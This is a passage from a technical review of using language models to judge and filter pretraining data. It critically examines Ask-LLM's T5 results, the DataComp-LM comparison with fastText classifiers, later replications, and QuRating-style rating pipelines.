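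| Quality classifier | 797M | 88.7 | 87.7 | 40.5 | 35.0 | 20.2 | 65.4 |
| Perplexity (T5-Small) | 301M | 87.6 | 85.2 | 36.8 | 33.8 | 17.7 | 60.9 |
| Ask-LLM (Gemma-7B) | 1.5B | 88.2 | 87.8 | 44.2 | 37.1 | 22.7 | 78.2 |

Ask-LLM has the best score on every test here except GLUE, where it equals full data. The learners' GLUE scores are close, though. Even the perplexity filter, which did badly on most other tests, is within 1.1 points of the best score. Ask-LLM and full data also have identical scores on SuperGLUE (82.5) and on a news-summarisation test (20.8). The three exact ties may be a coincidence or a copying error.

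The MMLU gain of 3.5 points over full data is weaker evidence than it looks. In the first version of the paper by Sachdeva and colleagues, training on a random 20 per cent sample gave an MMLU score of 43.3, 2.6 points above full data. Random sampling doesn't favour better documents, so a difference of that size can arise from chance or a side effect of repetition. Training on Flan-T5-XL's selection gave 43.6 on MMLU, almost the same as the random sample, and 33.0 on BIG-Bench Hard, below the random sample's 34.8.

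The question-answering results are more convincing. Ask-LLM exceeded random sampling by 6.7 points with Gemma-7B at 10 per cent and by 7.0 points with Flan-T5-XL at 20 per cent. One would expect the selection to help here, because the tests in this average include school science questions and the rubric's criteria include "usable knowledge of the world". However, T5-Small scored 36.4 on question answering when trained on Flan-T5-XL's selection, compared with 38.1 when trained on a random sample. The gain seems to depend on the trained model being large enough to use the knowledge.

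These results are evidence that a judge can predict which whole datasets improve a model. They are much weaker evidence that it can do so for single documents, because the researchers never trained on the middle or bottom of Ask-LLM's ranking.

### Effective model size

The 1.5 billion in the table is not a measured quantity. Effective model size is an estimate of how many parameters a T5 model would need to get the same scores without any data selection. For each test, Sachdeva and colleagues fitted the curve

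$$\text{model size}=A+e^{B+C\cdot\text{score}}$$

to the results of four ordinary T5 models: Small, Base, Large and XL. They then put the new learner's score into each curve and took the median of the answers. By this measure, a learner with 800 million parameters performed like an ordinary model of nearly twice its size.

Each curve has three constants fitted to only four points, which leaves little room to check whether it has the right shape. No point lies between T5-Large and T5-XL (about 3 billion parameters), so the 1.5 billion figure depends on the curve's assumed shape between them.

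The exponential also magnifies small differences. If A is zero and doubling a model's size adds 4 points on some test, each point multiplies the effective size by 1.19. A chance gain of one point would then raise an effective size of 800 million parameters to about 950 million. A similar effect may explain the gap in effective size between Density and random sampling. Their averages on the four tests that follow FLAN fine-tuning are 42.0 and 41.9, but their effective sizes differ by 89 million parameters.

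The median has a different weakness: a large loss on one test can leave it unchanged. The quality classifier's learner has almost the same effective size as the full-data learner, at 797 million, but it was 7.6 points worse at question answering. That difference would matter to a developer building a question-answering system.

The first version of the paper used a more modest summary, called over-scaling, which is the share of the gap to the next-largest model that a selection closes:

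$$100\cdot\frac{\text{score(Large, selected)}-\text{score(Large, full)}}{\text{score(XL, full)}-\text{score(Large, full)}}.$$

On 20 per cent samples, Sachdeva and colleagues reported that Flan-T5-XL's selection closed 33 per cent of the gap, compared with 2.8 per cent for Density and −6.5 per cent for random sampling. For T5-Small, the same judge's selection closed only 4.2 per cent. Closing a third of the gap sounds less impressive than nearly doubling in size. Part of that difference is real, because the two results come from different judges and sample sizes, but the choice of summary probably contributes too.

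### What "70 per cent faster" refers to

The published speed-ups come from a different setting, in which Sachdeva and colleagues trained T5-Large on 60 per cent of C4 with Flan-T5-XL as the judge. They report that it learned faster than a learner trained on all of C4, with speed-ups of 44 per cent for perplexity on a held-out set of high-quality text, 50 per cent for SuperGLUE and 70 per cent for GLUE. Their cost estimate treats the 44 per cent as a reduction in training. If the speed-ups are read that way, the learner needed about 293 billion tokens instead of 524 billion to match the full-data learner on perplexity, and about 157 billion to match it on GLUE.

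The 70 per cent in the abstract is the most favourable of the three numbers, and it comes from the test on which the trained models' scores differ least. When scores barely rise during training, a lead of a fraction of a point can correspond to hundreds of billions of tokens. Perplexity usually changes more smoothly, so the 44 per cent figure based on it is safer.

However, that figure has its own bias, because the held-out set consists of Wikipedia, news and other selected web text, which is close to the kind of text that scores well under the rubric. The order changes on ordinary C4 text, where Density and random sampling gave some of the lowest perplexities, according to a newsletter about the first version of the paper (dblalock, 2024).

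### Whether the scoring pays for itself

Several ICLR reviewers asked whether scoring every document costs more than it saves. Sachdeva and colleagues answered with estimates from their experiment logs.

| Model | Scoring C4 (hours) | One training run (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | 0.24 | 9.3 |
| T5-Base | 0.76 | – |
| T5-Large | 1.7 | 24 |
| T5-XL | 10 | – |
| T5-XXL | 49 | – |

With Flan-T5-XL as the judge and a 44 per cent shorter training run for T5-Large, the total is

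$$0.56\times 24+10=23.44$$

hours, compared with 24 hours without Ask-LLM. A single run therefore saves about 2 per cent, and if the reduction in training were 41 per cent instead of 44, it would save nothing. The real saving comes from reusing the scores. Over n runs it is

$$24n-(13.44n+10)=10.56n-10$$

hours, so ten runs save about 96 hours out of 240, or 40 per cent. If Flan-T5-XXL allowed the same reduction, its scores would pay for themselves only from the fifth run. For T5-Small, one scoring pass with Flan-T5-XL takes longer than a complete training run. The estimates leave out Gemma-7B, the judge behind the 1.5 billion figure.

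The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) draws the same condition from research on compute budgets. A selection method that uses a lot of compute is worthwhile only if enough training follows to make up for it. Yin and Rush's *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) counted the compute used for both selection and training in fine-tuning, and found that many powerful selection methods were almost never the best use of it. Selection by perplexity needed a learner five times the size of the scoring model to be worthwhile. In the T5 calculation, the scoring model is instead nearly four times the size of the learner. However, fine-tuning leaves much less training to save than pre-training does, so the fivefold rule doesn't apply directly to pre-training.

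Sachdeva and colleagues call their unit accelerator-hours, which would normally mean hours on a single chip. That can't be right for a run of this size. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so T5-Large needs about

$$6\times(8\times10^{8})\times(5.24\times10^{11})\approx 2.5\times10^{21}$$

operations. The true number may be about half that, because each token in a T5 model passes through either the encoder or the decoder. The experiments ran on TPU v5e chips, and Google Cloud's *TPU v5e* lists a peak of 197 trillion operations per second for each chip. Even at that peak, the run would take between 1,800 and 3,500 chip-hours, at least 70 times the published 24. Perhaps the 24 hours refer to a whole group of chips. With 256 chips, the run would have used 29 to 58 per cent of their peak capacity, which is an ordinary rate.

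The numbers still work as relative units. Scoring takes about two operations per parameter per token, so for a judge with N_J parameters that reads P tokens and a learner with N_L parameters that trains on T tokens,

$$\frac{\text{scoring}}{\text{training}}\approx\frac{2N_JP}{6N_LT}=\frac{N_JP}{3N_LT}.$$

For Flan-T5-XL and T5-Large this gives 0.44, close to the 10/24, or 0.42, from the published hours. The fit is worse for T5-Small, which should take about 2 hours to train on this scale, not the published 9.3. Small models often use accelerators inefficiently, and the researchers warn that other jobs frequently interrupted theirs. The comparison between 23.44 and 24 is probably sound as a rough estimate, but the 2 per cent difference is far smaller than the estimate's uncertainty.

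The same formula applies to a reviewer's worry about scoring corpora of 10 trillion tokens with judges of 7 billion parameters. If a learner with 70 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, scoring that many tokens would add about 3 per cent to the compute. If the developer kept a tenth of the text and trained on it once, scoring would add 33 per cent, because the judge would still have to score the discarded text.

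### Why larger judges suit larger learners

Sachdeva and colleagues ranked the five Flan-T5 judges by how well models trained on each judge's selections performed, with separate rankings for T5-Small and T5-Large. They found that the larger judges ranked higher for the larger learner. They named Flan-T5-Small the best judge for T5-Small and Flan-T5-XL the best for T5-Large. The perplexity filters showed no such trend.

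The first of these pairings isn't good evidence of self-knowledge, even though judge and learner have the same size and architecture. If self-knowledge explained the result, Flan-T5-Large should have been the best judge for T5-Large, and it wasn't. The prompt also didn't mention either learner, so the judge had no information about which model it was choosing for.

A better explanation is that the texts the large judges score highest are of little use to a small learner. Flan-T5-XL and XXL gave high scores to articles on obscure subjects, such as the networking device for the Amiga, but Flan-T5-Small ranked these articles near the bottom. A model with 60 million parameters may lack the capacity to store such facts. Research reviewed in *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* similarly found that easier data helped more under a small compute budget, and that harder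 or more varied data became better as the budget grew. If this explanation is right, the large judges' scores do reflect something real about the text, but the text's value depends on the model being trained, and the judges have no information about that model.

Larger judges may also follow the rubric better. That would explain why the data they selected worked well for T5-Large, but it should then have been the best data for T5-Small too, unless T5-Small was too weak to benefit.

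The trend may also be weaker than it appears. It rests on two learners, and ranks hide the size of the differences. Five judges would still be ranked one to five even if their learners scored within half a point of one another. Ranks are also relative, so if the large judges move up, the small ones have to move down. And the best judge for T5-Large was XL, although XXL is more than three times as large as XL.

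### Why judges that disagree train similar learners

The trend with judge size is also hard to reconcile with the finding that learners perform similarly whichever judge selected their text. Both can be true only if the differences between judges are consistent but small.

The similarity means little for large samples, because two selections that each keep 80 per cent of a corpus must share at least three quarters of their documents. Two selections that each keep 10 per cent can have almost no documents in common. If the scores followed bell curves, Flan-T5-XL and XXL, the two judges that agree most, would share about 40 per cent of their top tenth. Flan-T5-Large and XL would share about 10 per cent, the same as two random samples.

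Sachdeva and colleagues' explanation is that very different sets can be equally good as a whole. For example, two random tenths of C4 have few documents in common but should train similar models. Ask-LLM's selections beat random ones, though, so they must share some quality that random samples lack, even if they share few documents. A general preference for informative prose over fragments might be enough to produce that quality, if every judge had it at least weakly.

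Different judges could also appear to perform alike because the tests are insensitive. If GLUE scores barely differ between Ask-LLM and a perplexity filter, they can't be expected to show a difference between judges. The question-answering average would be a better measure, because the samplers differ by up to 17 points on it.

Neither explanation requires a judge to rank individual documents correctly. In the first version of the paper, Sachdeva and colleagues reported that even Flan-T5-Small's selections compared well with most other methods for training T5-Small or T5-Large. The same judge put the classified advertisements in the 91st percentile and the article on the Manchester lamps in the 8th, so a judge can evidently make obvious mistakes about single texts and still improve a training set.

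### Objections and replies

Three of the five ICLR reviewers objected that all the learners were encoder-decoder models. Most current language models have only a decoder, which continues a text one token at a time. Sachdeva and colleagues replied that Google had used a variant of Ask-LLM for Gemma 3, but that they could not release controlled comparisons. The Gemma 3 models, which have 1 to 27 billion parameters, are decoder-only, as the objection requires, but they differ from their predecessors in too many ways to isolate the effect of Ask-LLM. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, the developers also changed the architecture, increased the amount of multilingual text and trained on more tokens. They used distillation too, in which a model learns to match the probabilities that another model assigns to the next token. The report's comparisons concentrate on the architecture and on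 vision, and it gives no separate result for re-weighting the data by quality, the step based on Ask-LLM.

A reviewer also complained that 800 million parameters is too small for conclusions about large models. In reply, Sachdeva and colleagues cited work on data mixtures in which experiments on models of 106 to 616 million parameters accurately predicted results at 2.3 and 8 billion. But that work concerns how much text to take from each source, not which documents to keep. When Mohri and colleagues added shuffled text to a training set, it harmed a very small model and helped a larger one, so the value of filtering can change with model size.

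The same reviewer suspected that Ask-LLM looks good because C4 is noisy, and asked how much it could add to a cleaner corpus such as RefinedWeb. Sachdeva and colleagues conceded that the method would find little to remove if a similar filter had already processed the text. Earlier in 2025, Liu, Zhou and colleagues had tested this in *QuaDMix* by training models with 530 million parameters on selections from RefinedWeb. Ask-LLM's selection averaged 35.5 on their tests, compared with 32.3 for random sampling, so the method still helped on cleaner text. Two classifier filters did better, at 36.7 and 37.4. Ask-LLM's weak point was mathematics, where it scored 2.3, compared with 2.8 for random sampling.

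Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FIRE*, found almost no benefit from Ask-LLM on SlimPajama, another cleaned corpus. Their model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 47.6 with Ask-LLM and 47.5 with either random sampling or Density, which adds to the suspicion that Density amounts to random sampling. The comparison isn't quite fair to Ask-LLM, because Xu and colleagues used a prompt to label text and then trained a T5-based classifier on the labels. The classifier may have lost part of the judge's ability. The comparison does address another gap in the T5 experiments, which tested learners mainly after fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues tested theirs by putting examples in the prompt, with no fine-tuning.

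Their averages are nearly equal, but their scores on individual tests differ widely. Ask-LLM gained 4.4 points on ARC-Easy, a test of school science, but lost 3.2 on HellaSwag, which is about everyday scenes, and 4.0 on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. The ARC-Easy gain is the same kind of gain that T5-Large made in question answering.

One reviewer had such losses in mind when asking whether a filter for informative text would sacrifice broader abilities. Sachdeva and colleagues gave the example of a model that has never read ungrammatical English and is then asked to play someone who speaks the language poorly. As evidence that Ask-LLM largely avoids such losses, they cited improved perplexity on high-quality text and good results on varied tests after fine-tuning.

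The cited "no free lunch" theorem, by Ayed and Hayou, guarantees only that such a filter can't beat random sampling on some test, which could be too contrived for any developer to care about, unlike HellaSwag and PIQA. If a rubric based on usable knowledge of the world tends to remove text about ordinary life, then the judge's "yes" predicts training value for some common tests and not for others.

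## DataComp-LM and the gap between human approval and training value

Sachdeva and colleagues invented Ask-LLM and also chose the methods they compared it with in the T5 experiments, so tests by other researchers are especially valuable. *DataComp-LM* reports one of the earliest, in which documents selected by Ask-LLM trained a worse model than documents selected by a classifier that uses only words and pairs of words. But when the researchers asked people which documents would be useful for training, Ask-LLM's judgments matched theirs better than the classifier's did.

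### An independent test

DataComp-LM is a testbed for training data. Its researchers kept the models, training procedure and tests the same, so that differences in the results should come from the data. For the comparison that includes Ask-LLM, they trained a separate model with 1.4 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens selected by each filter. These were decoder-only models, which the ICLR reviewers had noted were absent from the T5 experiments.

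Every filter started from Common Crawl pages that had already passed RefinedWeb's hand-written rules and the removal of near-duplicates. The main measure, CORE, averages 22 tests, including HellaSwag, ARC-Easy, SQuAD and a set of quiz-show questions. The tests involve no fine-tuning, though most put a few worked examples in the prompt. Guessing succeeds more often on some tests than on others, so the researchers rescaled each accuracy a using the accuracy g that guessing would achieve:

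$$\frac{a-g}{1-g}.$$

On a test with four options, for example, an accuracy of 40 per cent becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 20 per cent.

| Filter | CORE | All 53 tests |
|---|---|---|
| No quality filter | 27.5 | 14.6 |
| PageRank (sites that many others link to) | 26.1 | 12.9 |
| Removal of documents with similar meaning | 27.1 | 13.8 |
| Classifier on embeddings | 27.2 | 14.0 |
| Ask-LLM | 28.6 | 14.3 |
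| Perplexity | 29.0 | 15.0 |
| Top-k logits (a relative of perplexity) | 29.2 | 14.7 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 | 15.4 |

Ask-LLM beat the unfiltered baseline by 1.1 points on CORE but fell 0.3 points short of it on the full set of tests. Even the CORE gain may be chance, because DataComp-LM elsewhere treats a one-point gap between two deduplication methods as within the normal variation between runs. By that standard, the results barely distinguish Ask-LLM from no filter and don't distinguish it from the two perplexity-like filters.

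The 1.6-point lead of fastText over Ask-LLM is more credible, but it isn't large either. DCLM-Baseline, the dataset built with this classifier, scored 30.2, 31.1 and 31.7 on CORE in three comparisons at this scale. The advantage of fastText over no filter is much better established. For a 7-billion-parameter model, filtering with fastText raised CORE from 39.7 to 44.1.

The researchers made some effort to test Ask-LLM fairly, trying several judges, prompts and document lengths at a small scale and reporting the best combination. The judge was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which read the first 1,024 tokens of each document. The score was the combined probability of "Yes" and "yes". The prompt told the judge to answer "yes" if a document met most of four criteria: good structure or useful examples of natural text, useful facts or insights, help with open-ended tasks such as writing letters and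 poems, and no harmful content. Unlike the original rubric, this one could let a harmful document pass if it met the other three criteria.

The researchers did not try Ask-LLM on larger models because of the compute it requires. If a filter keeps 15 per cent of the text, the judge has to score 192 billion tokens to supply 28.8 billion for training. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, scoring takes about eleven times as much compute as training the learner, or somewhat less because the judge skips the ends of long documents. A fastText classifier needs a tiny fraction of that compute.

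### What people approved of

DataComp-LM examined whether people would be likely to produce an excellent training set if they could read the whole pool and pick the best documents. It recruited 16 English-speaking volunteers, all graduate students or professors in AI, to label 499 random documents as good or bad for training a language model. Three people labelled each document, and the majority vote became its label.

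The instructions encouraged the annotators to look at the tests the model would face. The annotators also had to consider whether a document would help with open-ended tasks, such as writing to a friend or cooking a dish, and whether it contained anything harmful. The examples of bad documents included a list of phone numbers for a prayer line and an ad for a radio show about 1980s rock. The good examples included a noodle recipe and a clumsily written article on the pros and cons of travel books.

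The researchers compared the labels with a filter's scores using ROC-AUC, the chance that the filter scores a randomly chosen good document above a randomly chosen bad one. If people approve of three documents and reject two, there are six pairs of one good and one bad document. A filter that scores the good document higher in five of the six pairs has a ROC-AUC of 83 per cent. Random scores would give about 50 per cent.

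Ask-LLM reached about 82 per cent. The best and worst fastText filters, which differed in their training examples, both reached about 73 per cent. The researchers had also trained a model on each filter's selection, roughly the top 15 per cent of the pool. The model trained on Ask-LLM's selection scored about 28.5 on CORE, while several models trained on fastText selections scored above 31.

Agreement with people therefore did not predict which filter would train the best model. The researchers also found no relationship for most of the individual tests. Filters that agreed more with people seemed to do slightly better on StrategyQA, a test of multi-step reasoning, and slightly worse on SQuAD, but both trends were weak.

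This is good evidence for the weakest of the three claims about the judge, that it can tell good text from bad as a person would. How good it is depends on how well people agree with one another, and the published counts allow a rough estimate. All three annotators agreed on 281 documents. On each of the other 218, only one of the three possible pairs of annotators agreed. The chance that two annotators gave the same verdict was therefore

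$$\frac{281+218/3}{499}=0.71,$$

which matches the 71 per cent agreement that the researchers report. Whenever two annotators agreed, the third joined them 79 per cent of the time, since 281/(281 + 218/3) is 0.79. A person who was equally accurate on good and bad documents would then have a ROC-AUC of 79 per cent. The judge's 82 per cent isn't strictly comparable, because a graded score has an advantage over a plain yes or no, while the judge also had to face the documents on which people disagreed. Still, it seems to have matched the group's opinion about as well as an individual member did.

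Some of this agreement probably comes from the instructions. The prompt and the annotators' guidance both mention letters, poems, emails and harmful content, so the judge and the annotators were applying similar criteria. Annotators with other criteria might have agreed with the judge less.

The same results weaken the second claim, that the judge can predict which text improves a model. The annotators were experts who were asked to judge usefulness for training, not good writing. The judge reproduced their opinions well, but training on its selection worked only slightly better than training on an unfiltered sample. Perhaps the judge and the experts share a mistaken idea of what helps a language model. The researchers suggest that people might choose documents with too little variety, but they did not test this.

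Another possible explanation is that the most important choice is among acceptable documents, which the labels do not rank. If people approve of half the documents and a filter keeps 15 per cent, even a filter that never keeps a rejected document must discard 70 per cent of the approved ones. The classifier could therefore choose better among acceptable documents while making more mistakes about bad ones.

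The study is also small. A nine-point gap in ROC-AUC across 499 documents is unlikely to be chance, but all the annotators belonged to one profession, and the comparison covers only one configuration of Ask-LLM at one model size. No one trained a model on text that people had selected, which would have required far more labels. The study does not bear on the self-knowledge claim, because Mistral was selecting text for other models.

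### Why the ranking differs from the T5 result

In the T5 experiments, Ask-LLM clearly beat both a classifier and the perplexity filters. The two studies differ in almost every respect.

| | T5 experiments | DataComp-LM |
|---|---|---|
| Starting text | C4 | Common Crawl after RefinedWeb's rules |
| Learner | Encoder-decoder, up to 800M parameters | Decoder-only, 1.4B parameters |
| Judge | Flan-T5 models and Gemma-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
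| Share kept | 10 to 80 per cent | About 15 per cent in the human study |
| Passes over the selected text | About 28 for a tenth of C4 | Roughly one |
| Reference text for the classifier | Wikipedia and books | Instructions and explanations |
| Perplexity model's training text | Web pages | Wikipedia, books and scientific papers |
| Tests | Mostly after fine-tuning | Without fine-tuning |

The best-supported explanation is that the classifier compared with Ask-LLM in the T5 experiments was probably weak. DataComp-LM trained fastText classifiers on different reference texts and used each to choose data for a 7-billion-parameter model. With no classifier, the model scored 38.3 on CORE. A classifier trained on Wikipedia lowered the score to 35.7, and one trained on a mixture like that used for GPT-3, which includes Wikipedia and books, lowered it to 37.5. Only the classifier trained on instructions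 and explanations raised it, to 41.0.

The perplexity filters differ in a similar way. A model trained on web pages gives low perplexity to stock web phrases, while one trained on encyclopaedia articles, books and papers gives low perplexity to text resembling those sources, so its scores may be a better guide to useful text. This could explain why perplexity did so much better in DataComp-LM, but the researchers did not compare the two kinds of model.

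The cleaner starting text is a less convincing explanation, because Ask-LLM still helped on the cleaned corpus in *QuaDMix*, though it barely helped on the one in *FIRE*. Cleaning may reduce Ask-LLM's benefit, but it doesn't always eliminate it.

DataComp-LM offers indirect evidence on whether the type of model being trained matters. It trained two other architectures on some of its datasets, one resembling Gemma and the other a very different design called Mamba, and their scores correlated strongly with the original ones. However, both predict text one token at a time, as the original model does, so the experiment doesn't show how an encoder-decoder model would respond. Model size seems to matter little within the testbed, since results at 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.956 across ten methods.

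The threshold could matter more than the choice between fastText and Ask-LLM. When the researchers kept the top 10, 15 and 20 per cent of documents by fastText score, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.0, 39.8 and 38.7, a wider range than the gap between the two methods in the main comparison. Ask-LLM might have done better with a different threshold, but the paper does not report its scores across a range of thresholds.

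Nobody seems to have tested how repeating data affects the ranking. DataComp-LM probably involved little or no repetition. At this scale, 1.64 trillion tokens of Common Crawl are available. RefinedWeb's recipe keeps about 13 per cent of them, and keeping 15 per cent of those leaves 32 billion, slightly more than the model trained on. The many passes in the T5 experiments might have favoured dense, factual documents, because a model can still learn from them on a second or third pass.

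The choice of tests is another plausible cause. CORE includes HellaSwag and PIQA, the tests on which Ask-LLM did badly in *FIRE*, and puzzles such as completing a sequence of brackets, where knowledge of the world helps little. The T5 experiments gave more weight to questions that require knowledge.

### How a simple classifier can win

A fastText classifier learns a list of numbers for each word and each pair of neighbouring words, averages them over the document and computes a probability from the average. It can't follow an argument or check a fact. The DataComp-LM researchers trained theirs on 200,000 good examples and 200,000 random web documents. Half of the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with responses. The other half were questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", each with its highest-rated answer.

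Nait Saada and colleagues studied why such filters work, using a similar classifier that takes document embeddings as input. This kind of classifier gives low scores to anything common on the web, so it in effect filters the trusted collection too, favouring the parts that least resemble ordinary web pages.

To check this, the researchers divided one trusted collection, KnowledgePile, into ten parts by classifier score. They measured how well models trained on increasingly strict selections could predict each part. Prediction kept improving for the top-scoring part and became much worse for the bottom one. The top part was also closer to the school science questions in ARC-Easy. Fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on that part improved its ARC-Easy score more than fine-tuning on the whole collection did.

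If the filter does more than imitate the trusted text, a model trained on the filtered text might outperform one trained on the trusted text itself. There is rarely enough trusted text to test this, so Nait Saada and colleagues built a larger set. They used OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and responses, to select a fifth of a web corpus, and treated that fifth as the new trusted text. A model trained on it reached 50.1 per cent accuracy. They then trained a second classifier on the new trusted text and kept the 1 per cent of the web corpus that it scored highest. A model trained on that selection reached 53.8 per cent.

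They also compared the classifier with importance sampling, which matches the trusted collection's mix of text as closely as possible. With OpenOrca as the target, importance sampling produced models that predicted OpenOrca better but did worse on the tests.

None of this shows that the classifier measures quality in general. Nait Saada and colleagues propose a stricter criterion, which they call data-conditioning. Clean data is better than dirty data in this sense if a model trained on the clean data predicts the dirty data at least as well as a model trained on the dirty data itself:

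$$L(\theta_{\text{clean}},D_{\text{dirty}})\le L(\theta_{\text{dirty}},D_{\text{dirty}}),$$

where L is the prediction loss and θ stands for the trained model. With unlimited data and perfect training this could hardly happen, since nothing should beat practice on the text in the test. In real training it can, because clean text is easier to learn from. When the researchers shuffled the words in varying shares of the documents, models trained on mixtures with less shuffling mostly did predict the more heavily shuffled mixtures better. The classifier's scores produced no such pattern. The researchers conclude that this kind of filter should be seen only as a way to bring training data closer to what the tests reward.

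Removing bad text, which they also describe as the main value of filtering, can't fully explain fastText's success in DataComp-LM. A classifier trained on Wikipedia should reject error messages and spam too, yet using one gave worse results than using no classifier. The successful classifier differed in its reference text, which consists of questions and instructions with answers. Many of the tests have a similar form. Leaked test questions don't seem to be the reason, at least for MMLU and HellaSwag. When the DataComp-LM researchers removed passages that overlapped with those two tests and trained a new model, its scores rose slightly.

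Much of the knowledge about training value therefore came from people, who tried several reference texts and kept the one that gave the best results. The classifier only generalised from their choice. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) takes this approach further by selecting documents that resemble the training examples of benchmarks, without any assumption about what quality is. An Ask-LLM judge gets no examples of what the benchmarks measure and has to work from a few sentences about good documents.

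Surface features can be quite informative about training value. For instance, the ratio of response length to prompt length was the most reliable of the four measures Necula and colleagues compared.

The classifier can badly misjudge individual documents. In *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a fastText classifier on the same kinds of reference text as DataComp-LM. It gave a score of zero to many well-written news articles, including a report on companies' donations during the COVID-19 pandemic, and 100 per cent to many documents of meaningless code-like text. Seo and colleagues suggest that news scored low because it is common on the web but rare among questions and answers, and that meaningless symbols scored high because they resemble the code and mathematics in OpenHermes. A person would immediately reverse these scores, and an Ask-LLM judge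 probably would too. But the classifier still selected better training data overall despite mistakes of this kind.

### Later comparisons

Few later studies have run Ask-LLM again. Seo and colleagues left it out of their experiments partly because perplexity had beaten it in DataComp-LM, and used perplexity to represent the model-based filters. The difference was only 0.4 points, which is a weak reason to exclude Ask-LLM. Their own filter, which needs only the mean and spread of word frequencies in each document, outperformed perplexity on average across 20 tests. They didn't compare it with DataComp-LM's winner, a fastText classifier trained on instructions and explanations, so we don't know which of the two is better.

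*Language Model-Driven Data Pruning Enables Efficient Active Learning* (Azeemi, Qazi and Raza, 2026) did include Ask-LLM, but for a different purpose. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which unlabelled examples people should label next, so that a model learns as much as possible from few labels. Choosing from a large pool is slow, so the researchers first cut the pool to a quarter of its size. In the Ask-LLM version, Gemma-2B read each example and answered whether it was suitable for training a model on the task. The usual selection algorithm then picked 1 per cent of the dataset for labelling, and the researchers repeated the process five times.

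The experiments used four datasets with two selection algorithms each. After the final round, randomly reducing the pool had beaten Ask-LLM in five of the eight settings.

| Task and selection algorithm | Random | Ask-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, IDDS | 25.00 | 25.06 |
| Translation, NSP | 30.09 | 30.46 |
| Email summaries, IDDS | 29.96 | 29.00 |
| Email summaries, NSP | 29.53 | 30.07 |
| Film reviews, Coreset | 92.99 | 91.64 |
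| Film reviews, least confidence | 92.53 | 90.33 |
| News topics, Coreset | 94.06 | 93.83 |
| News topics, least confidence | 94.08 | 93.86 |

Ask-LLM did worse in all four classification settings, by up to 2.2 points. A model learning to sort film reviews into positive and negative may need to train on short, careless reviews as well as the well-structured ones the prompt favours. The question in this prompt concerned the actual task, unlike the original Ask-LLM question, so the result is evidence against the claim that a judge can predict training value. The evidence is only indirect, because another algorithm made the final choice of examples. The learners were also small, with fewer than 140 million parameters.

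The researchers' own method, ActivePrune, uses the same kind of question on fewer examples. It first keeps the examples that a very simple language model predicts well, as measured by perplexity. The judge then scores some of the rest, and the highest-scoring ones return to the pool. After each round, ActivePrune adjusts the perplexity scores to favour kinds of text that have had little attention so far. It beat the other ways of reducing the pool in all eight settings after the final round. In the one setting that the researchers timed, reducing the pool took 840 seconds with ActivePrune and 36,010 with Ask-LLM.

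This division of labour suits the judge's apparent strength, since the judge can recover informative text that perplexity rejects as unusual. But ActivePrune also adjusts for variety, which may account for some of its success, so the comparison doesn't show how much the judge's answers contributed.

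## QuRating, FineWeb-Edu and DataMan, where models rate named qualities

An Ask-LLM judge has to read every document in a corpus, and the word "informative" leaves much of the standard up to the judge. In later methods, the judge rates a named quality, such as educational value, in only a small sample of documents. A much smaller model then learns to predict those ratings and scores the rest of the corpus.

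Models seem to rate text more consistently when asked about a specific quality. In *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o rated 120,000 Portuguese web pages. The researchers found in preliminary tests that broad questions about a page's overall quality could lead to inconsistent ratings, which they attribute to the ambiguity of "text quality". They therefore asked about narrower qualities, including educational value.

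### How a small model copies a large one

The pipeline usually has five steps.

1. The developers write a rubric for the quality and try out a few wordings.
2. A large judge rates a random sample, typically several hundred thousand documents.
3. A small classifier learns to predict the judge's rating from a document's embedding. The developers hold back some of the rated documents to check its predictions.
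4. The classifier scores every document in the corpus.
5. The developers choose a threshold, often by training small learners on several selections, and keep the documents above it.

For FineWeb-Edu, the best-known dataset of this kind, the judge model had 70 billion parameters. The embedding model trained to copy its ratings had 110 million, so it needed roughly 640 times less arithmetic per token. Scoring 15 trillion tokens still took 6,000 H100 GPU-hours.

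In *Gaperon*, a report on a family of French and English models, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) measure how closely a small classifier can copy a larger model's quality labels. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model label 500,000 documents as low, medium or high in quality, then trained the classifier on those labels. The classifier gave the same label as the Llama model to 81 per cent of 10,000 test documents, and it confused "high" with "low" only 109 times.

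In *Judging Quality Across Languages*, Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) found that their small models agreed with human ratings slightly better than the judges whose ratings they were trained on. They attribute this partly to the small models' finer scale, which includes decimal scores, and partly to the strength of the embedding model. Training on a judge's ratings may also average out some of its random errors.

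Training a small model on the ratings doesn't average out their systematic errors. The small model isn't given the rubric, and it learns whatever features of a text predict the ratings, including features that merely tend to accompany the quality being rated.

### QuRating: which of two texts has more of it?

In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of texts on four qualities: writing style, the expertise a reader needs, facts and trivia, and educational value. They gave clear explanations and step-by-step reasoning as examples of educational value, and told the model to prefer obscure facts to common knowledge when judging facts and trivia. Unlike the Ask-LLM prompt, their four questions were not about training a language model.

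The researchers used pairs because the judge was better at comparing texts than at scoring them one at a time. They ranked ten texts by writing style and compared their ranking with the judge's. Scores from 1 to 10 gave a Kendall's tau of 0.61, which means about 80 per cent of pairs were in the same order. Pairwise comparisons gave 0.79, or about 90 per cent, though ten texts is a very small sample. On 1,600 pairs with a clear difference, the judge agreed with the researchers more than 97 per cent of the time on three of the qualities and 92 per cent of the time on facts. This supports the weakest claim about judges, that they can tell good text from bad as a person would, but only for easy cases and by the standards of the people who wrote the questions.

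A filter needs one score per document, and the Bradley-Terry model turns comparisons into scores. It assumes that the probability of the judge preferring text B to text A depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$p_{B\succ A}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_B-s_A)}}.$$

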